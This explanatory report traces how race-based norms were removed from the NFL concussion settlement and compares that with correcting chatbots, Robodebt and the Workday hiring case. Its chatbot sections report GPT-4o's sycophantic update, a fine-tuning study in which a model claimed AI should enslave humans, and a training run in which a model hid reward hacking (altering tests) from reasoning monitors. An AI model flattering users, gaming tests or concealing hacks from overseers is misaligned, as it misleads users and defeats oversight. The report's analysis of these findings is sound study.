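A T-score of 40 is one standard deviation below the group's average, and 30 is two below. Level 1.5 requires scores about 1.7 to 1.8 standard deviations below the expected level, and Level 2 requires scores about two below. A player must score that low in at least two of five areas of thinking, including at least one of attention, planning or memory.

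### One score, different results

Many doctors in the program used race-norming, which means comparing each player's test scores with those of a reference group of his own race. They relied mainly on tables by the psychologist Robert Heaton, in which the Black group had lower average scores.

Suppose the White group averages 42 points on a memory test and the Black group averages 36, with a standard deviation of 9 in both. A race-neutral table uses 39. A player counts as impaired on this test if his T-score is 32.5 or lower. (All these numbers are invented.)

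| Raw score | Black norms | White norms | Race-neutral norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | T = 36.7, not impaired | T = 30.0, impaired | T = 33.3, not impaired |
| 22 | T = 34.4, not impaired | T = 27.8, impaired | T = 31.1, impaired |

In this example, the old norms count a White player as impaired at 26 points or lower, but a Black player only at 20 or lower. The two groups' averages differ by two-thirds of a standard deviation. In one real case, the special masters, whom the judge had appointed to decide appeals, found that the race adjustment would have moved a score by almost a full standard deviation.

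Race could also enter the calculation earlier, when doctors classified each player's ability before his injuries as below average, average or above average. They used a word-reading test, demographic information or both, and some versions of this estimate included race. A player in a lower class needed lower scores to show a decline, so including race could subject a Black player to a stricter cut-off as well as a more lenient reading of his results.

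Psychologists had introduced race norms in the 1990s as a rough substitute for social and economic background, which affects test scores. The norms were defensible in a clinic, where a doctor might otherwise diagnose dementia in a healthy man who had always scored low because he went to bad schools. But Heaton's Black reference group was a small sample from San Diego, according to Axios' *Fighting racial bias in NFL brain injury payouts* (2021).

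A doctor can set race norms aside if a patient's family describes an obvious decline, but a payment rule with fixed cut-offs leaves much less room for that. For this reason, *Neuropsychological test performance of former American football players* criticizes the use of race norms in a rigid compensation formula. Mistakes also had different consequences in the settlement than they do in a clinic. A false alarm cost money to a league with $14.5 billion in annual revenue, while a missed diagnosis could leave a man who was unable to work without an award. Stricter norms for Black players reduced false alarms but increased missed diagnoses, so using them was a value judgment about who should bear the errors.

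### How the players exposed it

The settlement's text did not require race norms, and mentioned their availability only as one reason for choosing its tests. But in 2017 the NFL and the players' lead lawyers wrote a confidential guide for doctors that recommended the "full demographic correction", which included race.

A doctor examined Kevin Henry, a former Pittsburgh Steeler, that year and found impairment in three areas. The program denied his claim because the doctor had not used the "correct Heaton norms". A second doctor tested him in 2019, adjusted his scores for race and found no qualifying impairment. His lawyers said a one-point difference could have changed the result.

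Najeh Davenport's doctor did not adjust his scores for race, and the administrator approved an award. The NFL recalculated his results with the Heaton norms, found no qualifying impairment, and appealed. On August 20, 2020, a special master sent the case back so that the doctor could justify leaving race out.

Five days later Henry and Davenport sued the league, accusing it of intentional racial discrimination (*Class Action Complaint for Money Damages*, 2020). Brody dismissed the suit on March 8, 2021, but wrote that she remained concerned. The same day, she ordered the NFL and the players' lead lawyers to see a mediator (*Order*, 2021). The plaintiffs' lawyer, Cyril Smith, objected that the people who had created the system would now negotiate its repair (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Federal judge tosses suit over 'race-norming' in NFL dementia tests*, 2021). The objection was reasonable,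 and Brody later let Henry and Davenport join the talks.

The league promised on June 2, 2021, to stop race-norming and review past claims (Axios, *NFL pledges to halt "race-norming" practice, review past brain injury cases*, 2021). Christopher Seeger, the players' lead lawyer, had defended the practice but apologized that month. After consulting a panel of medical experts, the parties filed an agreement on October 20. Brody approved it on March 4, 2022 (Bloomberg Law, *NFL Settlement of Race-Norming Claims Gets Final Approval*, 2022).

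ABC News' *NFL, former players reach agreement to end race-norming in concussion settlement program* reports that the program may no longer use race norms, "whether Black or White", and that nobody can appeal an award on the grounds that a doctor didn't use them. The league pays for the expert panel to develop permanent race-neutral norms. The same agreement provided for automatic rescoring of past claims that race adjustments had affected. The transplant network, by contrast, banned race-based eGFR more than five months before its correction for past use took effect.

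### What rescoring changed

The administrator, a company called BrownGreer, reported the first results in August 2022. The figures come from WHYY's *More Black NFL retirees win dementia cases in rescored tests* (2022) and from a news report of the same month, *NFL concussion settlement*:

| Result | Players | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Early or moderate dementia, with a cash award | 61 | 9.4% |
| Milder impairment, with up to $35,000 of tests and treatment | 246 | 38.1% |
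| No new benefit | 339 | 52.5% |

WHYY describes nearly half of the players as qualifying for dementia awards, but most of these men qualified only for medical benefits. The 61 cash awards from the first rescoring still raised the number of dementia awards by about a tenth, from the total of 586 that Athletic Business' *NFL to End 'Race-Norming' in Brain Injury Settlements* gives for the period before the agreement.

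According to WHYY, BrownGreer started with these players because they had met the program's other testing requirements and would have qualified if they had been White. More than half still gained nothing, probably because the new norms lie between the old Black and White ones. In the example, a Black player with 24 points would have qualified under the White norms but does not qualify under the race-neutral ones. A White player with the same score who makes a claim today would not qualify either.

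Reports disagree about how many tests the administrator had to rescore without a new request. Genetic Literacy Project's *NFL ordered to dump race based formula for determining concussion damage* (2022), which reprints a news story about the court order, puts the number at several thousand. WHYY says thousands of players outside the first group could ask for rescoring or a new test. *NFL concussion settlement* describes the 646 as men who had submitted new claims, which is hard to reconcile with the automatic process in the agreement.

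The program's published totals don't list payments on rescored claims separately. WHYY puts the average award in the first group at a little over $600,000, or about $37 million for 61 players. If the other 246 used their full medical allowance, they would add $8.6 million, bringing the total to roughly $45 million. Before the rescoring, Dale (2022) reported in *Judge approves plan between NFL, players to eliminate racial bias* that the expected cost was $100 million or more, and ABC News' sources had spoken of hundreds of millions. Later awards may have narrowed that gap, since the first group was only a fraction of those affected.

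The latest available count suggests otherwise, but it is hard to interpret. In May 2025 The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that 308 players had qualified for additional benefits after race-norming ended, one more than in August 2022. The figure probably covers only the first rescoring. If not, almost nobody else qualified in the nearly three years between the two counts.

By then, the program had paid more than $1.3 billion to 1,846 players across all diagnoses. BrownGreer's *NFL Concussion Settlement* now lists $1.36 billion paid and $1.47 billion payable.

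### Stored scores and an open-ended fund

Unlike the transplant hospitals, BrownGreer did not need to search for old evidence, because doctors had already recorded the raw scores for players' claims. The NFL had used such scores to recalculate Davenport's results. Rescoring meant looking up the same scores in a different table. If the program had kept only T-scores or final diagnoses, it would have had to reconstruct the raw scores or test everyone again.

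The settlement also had a list of people who might have a claim, with 20,555 registered members in August 2020 and 20,573 by BrownGreer's current count. No comparable list covered kidney patients whom no doctor had referred.

The NFL's settlement fund has no cap, so a new award to a Black player doesn't reduce what other players receive, whereas a kidney given to one patient is unavailable to others on the waiting list. The lack of a cap removed one source of opposition but gave the league a financial reason to resist.

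The league's separate disability plans, which pay benefits to former players, also used cognitive tests with race norms, according to a lawsuit filed in 2023. The plans deny wrongdoing and say they told their doctors in June 2021 to stop making race adjustments. That change applied only to later evaluations, and earlier ones were not quickly corrected even though the scores were stored and money was available.

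Almost five years passed before the plans agreed to correct old decisions. Bloomberg Law's *NFL Benefit Plans Strike Deal Over Cognitive Test Race-Norming* (2026) reports that a settlement proposed on May 29, 2026, would require the plans to rescore non-White players' tests dating back to 2012. A judge in Maryland gave preliminary approval on June 1, according to Mealey's *'Rescoring' Settlement In NFL Benefits Lawsuit Wins Preliminary Approval* (2026). Nobody yet knows how many players will gain benefits.

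Brody already supervised the concussion settlement, so she could dismiss a lawsuit and still order the parties to fix the problem it had raised, set a deadline for an agreement, and make the existing administrator carry out the agreement. The players in the disability plans, by contrast, had to start a new case.

### Players who still got nothing

Rescoring shows only how a player was doing on the day of his test. A man who just missed the cut-off in 2017 may have had much worse dementia by 2022, so the agreement also allowed new tests. But he had to request them and attend appointments, which is hard for someone losing his memory.

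Amy Lewis, an advocate whose husband, Ken Jenkins, played in the league, estimated in August 2022 that race-norming had affected more than 4,000 players and that only about 1,500 had contacted the program or begun the process. She made the estimate five months after the court's approval, so more players may have come forward since. She and other advocates planned to look for men who were homeless, divorced or isolated.

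New tests came too late for some players. Marvin Owens, who had played in the 1970s, learned in April 2022 that he could take one, and he died that July. Families can apply on behalf of players who have died, but they must rely on existing records. The plaintiffs had also asked the court to treat a rescored claim as if the player had filed it when he took the original test. The date matters because awards shrink as players get older.

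Race norms were only one obstacle to getting a dementia claim paid. By March 2022, the program had paid just three in ten dementia claims, according to Dale. One man died at 57 with severe brain disease, and a special master found that his dementia claim would fail even if the program rescored his tests without adjusting for race.

Lewis has accused BrownGreer of sending too many diagnoses to a review panel that then rejects them. Players have long complained that the program delays claims until the claimants die, which BrownGreer and the league deny. Some scrutiny is clearly necessary, since Johnson (2026) reports in *Law firms cheated in filing claims with NFL's $1 billion concussion settlement* that in June 2026 court officials barred five law firms for steering players to doctors who would diagnose Parkinson's disease with or without symptoms. The program had approved 57 of these firms'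 claims, worth more than $95 million, before an audit. But such cheating is a weak reason to delay automatic rescoring, which uses results the program already has and doesn't depend on a new diagnosis from a doctor whom the player's lawyer chose.

Jenkins and other critics also wanted the program to publish a racial breakdown of applicants and recipients. Insurance Journal (2021) reported that it was unclear whether the court would release it. Outsiders can count the men who gained from rescoring, but without the breakdown they can't check whether Black and White players with similar scores now have the same chance of an award.

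## Correcting values in chatbots already in use

The administrator of the NFL settlement could withdraw the race norms by looking up each player's scores in a different table. ChatGPT and similar chatbots have no such table. They run on large language models, programs that write text piece by piece by calculating what is likely to come next. The calculation uses billions of numbers, called parameters, which an automatic training process sets. No single parameter stands for race or honesty, so developers usually can't withdraw a value judgment by deleting a coefficient.

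### Where a chatbot's values come from

Developers first train a model to predict the next words in an enormous collection of web pages, books and papers. If thousands of medical documents include a formula that multiplies a Black patient's eGFR by 1.159, the model becomes likely to apply it when someone asks about kidney function, even if nobody at the company chose this or knows about it.

The company then trains the model to behave in particular ways. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps. First, the model learns to imitate ideal answers written by people or by other models. Second, it writes its own answers, which the training system rates, and the system adjusts the parameters to make highly rated answers more likely. The rating combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, is safe, appeals to users, and follows the Model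 Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. A written rule changes the model only if the examples, ratings or instructions reflect it.

Finally, the company adds instructions, called the system prompt, to each conversation before the user's first message. These might include being brief or avoiding flattery. They influence the model's answers without changing its parameters.

Suppose a company uses only two signals, a quality score from expert reviewers and the approval of users:

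rating = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

A user asks whether to put all his savings into a food truck, and the model writes two possible answers. (The numbers are invented.)

| Answer | Quality | Approval | Rating if w = 0.1 | Rating if w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the risks | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Training favors praise once the weight w exceeds about 0.29. Like the 0.96 in the invented hospital formula, w is a value judgment expressed as a single number. The hospital could delete the 0.96 and get different scores the same day, but w is part of the training process, so setting it to zero doesn't change a model already in use. The company has to train the model again.

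### Race adjustments in chatbots' answers

In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), Omiye, Lester and other physicians tested whether chatbots still recommended race adjustments. They put nine questions to ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, asking each question five times because a model's answers can vary. Two physicians judged all 45 answers from each model, and a third settled disagreements.

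When the researchers asked how to calculate eGFR and didn't mention race, ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes gave instructions that used it. Some answers attributed this to differences in muscle mass, an unproven explanation that a San Francisco hospital had once put on its lab reports. The models' answers about lung capacity mentioned race only if the question did. One GPT-4 answer put normal values for Black people 10–15% below those for white people. Several answers contained made-up equations.

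The models did better on the notorious claim that white people have larger brains, which all of them denied. Omiye and colleagues suggest that human ratings may have corrected answers on sensitive subjects. If so, the correction depended on what the raters thought to check, and they may have overlooked a kidney equation because it doesn't look like a racist claim.

Companies have long since replaced these models. The lung questions were especially hard because the American Thoracic Society had changed its advice in April 2023, a month before the testing began. The models' training text is very unlikely to have included the new advice.

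Old medical texts remain available after a medical society withdraws a rule, and this is the more lasting problem. The race multiplier in kidney function equations appeared in papers, textbooks and online calculators for more than twenty years, and articles about its removal usually repeat it. A model trained on this text learns both the old rule and the new one, and the old one has been in print for much longer.

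Developers who choose between versions of a model by their scores on an old exam can also end up keeping the outdated version. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, trained a small model on current cancer guidelines and then gave it an older test. Its score rose from 63.1 to 82.1 on liver cancer, where the guideline had not changed. On the most common type of lung cancer, where the guideline had changed greatly, its score fell from 32.7 to 23.2 because the answer key was largely out of date.

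### Estimating the hidden race term

Although a language model has no race coefficient to delete, researchers can estimate one from its answers. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, invented 20,000 patients with random ages, sexes and creatinine levels and listed each as Black or White. They asked three models to estimate every patient's GFR, then fitted an equation of the same form as the 2009 kidney equation to the answers. The result includes a multiplier for Black patients:

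| Source | Multiplier for Black patients |
|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 1.159 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 |

GPT-4's multiplier is almost the same as the withdrawn one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's is larger than the 1.212 in the older MDRD equation, so the model can't simply have applied either formula correctly. A similar experiment on lung function also found race adjustments.

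Besides wrongly using race, the models gave inaccurate estimates. GPT-4's estimates averaged 111.7, while the 2021 equation gives an average of 92.7 for the same invented patients. A hospital could avoid both errors by having the chatbot send the patient's data to an ordinary calculator that uses the 2021 equation.

The three models date from 2023 and 2024, so these multipliers don't describe today's chatbots. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested somewhat newer models on a different task, making diagnoses from text. GPT-5's accuracy did not differ significantly by race. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a few small but significant differences among men, but the researchers made 108 comparisons, and about five would look significant by chance. These results are reassuring about diagnosis, but a model could diagnose all groups equally well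 and still apply a race multiplier when someone asks for an eGFR.

### Telling a model that the rule has changed

A company can put the new guideline into the conversation instead of waiting for the next round of training. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested how well this works. They collected 1,709 changes in clinical guidelines and gave 14 models the old recommendation together with evidence from the new guideline.

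The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized 98.0% of the changes but fully applied only 77.9%. Many of the shortfalls were minor, and 91.6% of its recommendations were clinically correct. But incomplete answers can still be dangerous. Two clinicians who reviewed a sample of 300 answers found 144 incomplete, and 61 of those were clinically wrong.

An incomplete update could do harm. If a chatbot followed the instruction to leave out race but kept the other coefficients of the 2009 kidney equation, it would give every Black patient the old "non-Black" value, which the kidney task force rejected as too low. The answer would look up to date because it wouldn't mention race. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, a small model they studied in detail, had particular difficulty when one recommendation replaced another. It recognized 94.5% of replacements but fully applied 41.1%.

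Developers can train a model to stop producing particular information, which is known as unlearning. Using this to erase the old rule would cause a different problem, because some people still need it. Transplant staff use the old kidney equation to check whether a candidate should get back waiting time, and a doctor in a state that uses an old edition of the AMA *Guides* may need race-specific lung values for a disability rating. A useful chatbot has to be able to explain the withdrawn rules and when they still apply, but stop recommending them for new patients. Training a model to do this is harder than removing the rules altogether.

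Even the correct advice for new patients depends on where they live, because American and European laboratory bodies favor different kidney equations. A company that corrects its chatbot to follow American guidance therefore also chooses an equation for European patients.

### The GPT-4o update

Race adjustments came from old text, but in 2025 OpenAI introduced an unwanted value itself, through the ratings it used in training. It had released GPT-4o in May 2024 and updated it several times to change its personality and make it more helpful. On April 24, 2025, it began to roll out another update, which reached all users the next day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

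The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI saw a risk for people with mental health problems and for those who might come to depend on the chatbot emotionally.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the information ChatGPT had stored about each user, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The invented food truck example works the same way, although OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

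A thumbs-up is easy to collect and usually indicates a good answer, but it records how the user feels at that moment. A man told that his food truck is a brilliant idea has no reason to rate the answer badly until he runs out of money. The hospital algorithm that predicted cost had a similar flaw.

### Tests that missed the flattery

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of its skills and behavior, and the results were generally good. It then gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users seemed to like the new version. This second test was poorly suited to finding flattery because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had encouraged the flattery in training, so a model that had learned to win approval would likely score well.

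Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. The company weighed their impression against the good test results and went ahead with the release. None of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it and researchers at the company were studying related problems.

OpenAI later called the decision wrong. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behavior problems block a release even when the metrics are good, and to announce small changes as well as large ones. These reforms are sensible, but each new test covers a fault that someone has already thought of, and the testers noticed this one without a test.

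OpenAI then corrected the model far faster than American laboratories adopted the new kidney equation. By Sunday, April 27, two days after the rollout, it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began returning all users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Control explains part of the difference. Thousands of laboratories each had to change their own software, while OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own systems and can change it without anyone's permission. The same control had let it send the faulty update to everyone within two days. The fault was also easier to see, because users could read the flattery in ChatGPT's replies, whereas a patient could not tell from a lab report that the race term was delaying the start of her waiting time.

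### Why GPT-4o was hard to retire

The rollback removed one update but left GPT-4o in use. Many users still liked the model for its warmth, and some of them resisted when OpenAI tried to retire it.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT around the release of GPT-5, then brought it back for paying subscribers |
| January 29, 2026 | Announced a final retirement date |
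| February 13, 2026 | Retired it from ChatGPT for most users |
| April 3, 2026 | Ended access for business and education customers who had built custom chatbots on it |

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), GPT-4o came back after strong protests, and some people had become attached to it. In its announcement of the final retirement, OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

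The people affected by the race term had reason to want it removed once they understood what it did. With a chatbot that tends to please people, the users it influences most may be the ones who defend it, so their protests are weak evidence that the model was good for them. But the protests aren't evidence of harm either. A warm tone is different from false praise, and someone who writes better stories with one model than another is in a good position to know it.

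OpenAI eventually gave users more control over tone. It changed the personality of the later models GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and added settings for warmth and enthusiasm, along with styles such as "Friendly". This respects people's preferences about tone, but it works as a correction only if a friendlier setting doesn't also make the model more likely to approve of a bad plan. Training may not fully separate friendliness from approval.

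OpenAI justified the final retirement of GPT-4o partly on the grounds that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If that figure counts all ChatGPT users, it includes the many who couldn't choose GPT-4o because they didn't pay, so the share among those who could would be higher. With hundreds of millions of users, even 0.1% can be a large number of people.

Keeping the model available for another six months gave its users time to adjust, as a transition period would for veterans whose lung ratings are due to change. But it also prolonged the attachment that had made the first removal difficult. Even in February the withdrawal was incomplete, because OpenAI announced no change for outside developers, who could still build products on GPT-4o. GPT-4o's successors were short-lived. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on March 11, less than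 four weeks after GPT-4o. Unlike a kidney equation, which can stay in use for decades, a chatbot's personality can change several times a year, and each new version needs checking.

### Choosing a correction

The available methods differ in how fast they work and in what else they change:

| Method | Speed | Who gets the correction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Hours | Users of that product | The trained tendency remains |
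| New rule added to each question | Fast, once someone has the right text | Users of that product | The model may apply the rule incompletely |
| Rollback | About a day for GPT-4o | Users of that product | Old faults return and improvements are lost |
| Retraining | Usually much slower | Users of the new version | Other behavior may change |
| Editing selected parameters | Potentially fast | Users of the edited version | General ability may suffer |

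Instructions are a good emergency measure, as OpenAI's Sunday-night change showed, but they have limits. Zeng and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to prefer new guidance over old. The share of answers that kept outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and the share that were clinically correct rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share that fully applied the new guidance barely changed, from 58.5% to 59.3%. Most of the incomplete answers had some other defect, such as a missing condition or the wrong group of patients, which an instruction to ignore the old rule doesn't fix.

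A rollback is possible only if a good earlier version exists. OpenAI had one for GPT-4o. For race adjustments, a rollback would probably make things worse, because earlier models have usually learned from older medical text.

No method reaches every copy of a model. Some companies let anyone download their models' parameters, and they can't recall those copies. A hospital that runs a downloaded model has to install the correction itself, as a laboratory does with its own eGFR software.

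Retraining and editing change the parameters themselves. Huang and colleagues compared several methods on the small model Qwen3-4B, using the same cancer guidelines for each. They measured how often the model identified the stage of a cancer correctly, and also how well it handled a broader set of tasks from clinicians' real conversations with chatbots:

| Method | Cancer staging, % correct | Broader clinical score |
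|---|---|---|
| No update | 57.6 | 0.247 |
| Retraining, best format | 64.8 | 0.263 |
| Retraining, three other formats | 61.5–62.7 | 0.237–0.253 |
| Looking up guideline text, two methods | 59.6–60.0 | 0.177–0.195 |
| Editing, two methods | 57.9–63.8 | 0.087–0.099 |

The best training format presented several similar patients with one shared list of answers, so the model had to learn which differences between the patients mattered. It improved cancer staging without reducing the broader score. Editing, which seems closest to deleting a single coefficient, did the most damage. One of the two editing methods raised staging accuracy almost as much as the best retraining, but both cut the broader score by more than half, a drop that a developer who tested only staging would have missed.

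Even looking up the guidelines lowered the broader score, perhaps because the added text interfered with the model's answers. Qwen3-4B is far smaller than the models behind the leading chatbots, which may be affected much less. The result is still a reason for hospitals to test the whole system after each correction, as laboratories do when they change an equation.

Retraining can also alter a model's values in areas unrelated to the training material. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions, sometimes claiming that AI should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples explained that they wanted the flawed code for a computer security class. The code was equally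 insecure in both cases, so the difference came from the apparent purpose of providing it.

Although this experiment used bad examples and a company correcting a race adjustment would use good ones, it shows that a model can learn something much more general than its trainers intended. Thousands of examples that teach a model never to mention race in medicine might make it less willing to discuss late referrals of Black patients, or less able to help one of them claim lost waiting time.

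### When a correction hides the fault

Training can also remove the signs of a fault without removing the fault. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this reasoning for signs of cheating. One form of cheating is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high rating without doing the task properly, for example by changing the test for a computer program instead of fixing the program.

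In October 2026 Google reported that it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning in a small training run that was not part of any product (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*; Google, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results. During training, the use of words related to hacking fell by 61%, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

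Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to the signs of hacking, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. The number of hacks the model mentioned fell from 89 to 80. Someone who monitored the model by searching its reasoning for suspicious words would have seen an improvement while its behavior got worse.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking. It is less clear that the penalty also caused the increase in hacking, because the quoted passage doesn't include the amount of hacking in the second run.

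A company could make the same mistake with race adjustments. If raters marked down every eGFR answer that mentioned race, the model might learn to leave out the word and still give Black patients higher estimates. Reading the answers wouldn't reveal this, but Han and colleagues' method would, because it compares estimates for patients who differ only in recorded race. A similar test could detect flattery. A tester would present the same food truck plan once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and check whether the model's advice changed.

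## Finding and repairing decisions an AI system has already made

Retraining a chatbot changes only its future answers. People an earlier version misled or rejected are in the same position as kidney patients in autumn 2022, when the OPTN had banned the race term but had not yet given back any waiting time.

### What a repair needs

To repair past decisions, an institution needs five things:

- a list of the people affected, or a way to find them
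- the facts the system used about each of them
- a record of the rule and of the result it produced
- a replacement rule that works on the old facts
- something it can still give back

The NFL settlement had all five, including players' stored test scores. The transplant hospitals had a simple rule and could give back waiting time, but they often couldn't find the old blood tests.

When an AI system made the decision, both the method it used and the facts it was given are harder to recover. The 2009 kidney equation fits on one line and anyone can still run it, whereas a retired language model can run only if somebody kept its parameters. Even with the parameters, it may not reproduce an old answer, because that answer also depended on the system prompt, any documents the system looked up and whatever it had stored about the user. A kidney estimate needs a blood result, age and sex, which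 hospitals routinely record, but the input to a chatbot may be a long conversation that the user has since deleted.

Because a language model's answers vary, rerunning it may not show what would have happened to a particular person. Suppose a hiring tool unfairly marks down older applicants, and one woman it didn't recommend has her application retested. Testers run it 100 times through each version of the tool. The old version recommends her 30 times and the corrected version 60 times, so the corrected version might not have recommended her either.

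Of 100 similar applicants, the old version would reject 70 and the corrected version 40. If the correction never hurts such applicants, the fault caused 30 of the 70 rejections, or 43%. A court that asks whether the fault more likely than not caused a given rejection would have to answer no for all 70 applicants, even though the fault halved each one's chance of a recommendation. Nobody could tell which 30 were rejected because of the fault. Paying each of the 70 applicants 43% of the value of a lost recommendation would cost as much as paying 30 people in full. The OPTN had good reason to reject a flat credit for kidney patients, because blood tests could show how much time each had lost, but in this example no record could show which applicants lost a recommendation because of the fault.

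Often there is no recorded decision. In KFF's *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026), 32% of American adults said they used chatbots for health information or advice. If a chatbot wrongly tells a man that his kidneys are fine, he may never make an appointment. No institution decided anything about him, so no file shows that he should have seen a specialist.

### Robodebt

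Australia's Robodebt scheme was easier to undo because it used ordinary arithmetic. From 2015 to 2019, the government used automated calculations to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the system spread the person's income evenly over a longer period. The Conversation describes this as an unlawful way of apportioning income from tax records.

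Suppose a man had no work for the first half of the year and correctly claimed benefits. He then found a job and earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. His income for the year was A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. The system would treat him as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight he was unemployed, and would demand some of his benefits back. In practice, he would have to prove the average wrong. Putting that burden on him was a value judgment about who should lose out when information is missing.

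The government settled a class action in November 2020. According to The Conversation, it agreed to repay A$751 million that it had unlawfully collected, plus A$112 million in interest. SBS puts the total unlawful amount at A$1.76 billion, so about A$1 billion was probably debt the government had claimed but not yet collected, and could cancel.

The government had a record of each debt, with the person's name, the amount and any payments. Because the debts were unlawful, it could cancel them and pay people back without first agreeing on a better formula or working out what each person should have owed.

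Refunds did not make up for all the harm, as some people had gone without food and some had died by suicide. In 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, uncovered evidence of misfeasance, the wrongful use of legal authority. The claimants' lawyers then appealed the first settlement, and the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. A judge approved this on June 23, 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

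People had to register for this second payment. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the agency notified eligible people in November 2025 by mail, email, text message or their online government inbox. Anyone who didn't register by March 6, 2026, lost the right to compensation, as the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned. About 125,000 registered claimants will share the money, an average of A$3,800 each. The scheme had wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people, so many of them will get nothing from this second fund.

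Requiring registration made some sense, since a debt record doesn't show who went hungry. But a deadline is hardest on people who have moved house, are ill or no longer open letters from the government. It would have been fairer to pay everyone a basic amount automatically and ask only those who had suffered more to file a claim.

The government also had to make sure the compensation didn't cost people their current benefits. In September 2026 Parliament passed a bill to do this, listed in OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the payments would be exempt from tax and income tests and were due before the end of 2026, seven years after the scheme ended.

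### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruiting software and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. He sued Workday in February 2023, alleging that its AI tools discriminated against applicants like him. Workday denies this and says that employers, not its software, decide whom to hire. No court has decided who is right, but the case shows how hard it can be to find people an AI system may have harmed.

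One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let applicants aged 40 and over join an age discrimination claim. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people whose applications the AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened without recommending them, if the employer saw the result or the system rejected them automatically. Lin left the two sides to negotiate which ratings counted as a recommendation. The group would be much larger if only "strong" counted than if "fair" did too.

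Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue. It stores the applications, but its contracts bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data without a court order. With an employer's consent, it can look up the score an applicant received. An applicant's age is harder to determine because the records may not include it. Lin suggested estimating age from facts such as graduation year, which would work for many people but miss anyone who had left the year off to avoid age discrimination.

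The applicants' lawyers proposed letting people pick the companies they had applied to from a list of Workday's customers. According to HR Dive, a trade publication, Workday objected that publishing the list would hurt it and its customers, and the judge accepted that it could. Her *Order re Opt-In Plan* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, August 2025) set out a different process. Applicants had to list every employer they had applied to through Workday since September 2020. An outside administrator then compared their answers with a confidential list of employers that had used the AI features. If applicants matched and joined the case, the lawyers would ask the employers what the software had recommended.

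The process protected Workday's customers, but it relied on people hearing about the case and remembering job applications from up to five years earlier. Lin had raised the possibility of notifying applicants through Workday's platform, but the final plan ruled that out and required the plaintiffs to pay for notices on social media. According to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*, people had until March 7, 2026, to respond.

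More than 15,000 people joined. In September 2026 the plaintiffs also asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked her to break up the existing age-discrimination group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes its arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data did not include it. It also argues that two companies built the three disputed features and that each employer sets them up differently. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

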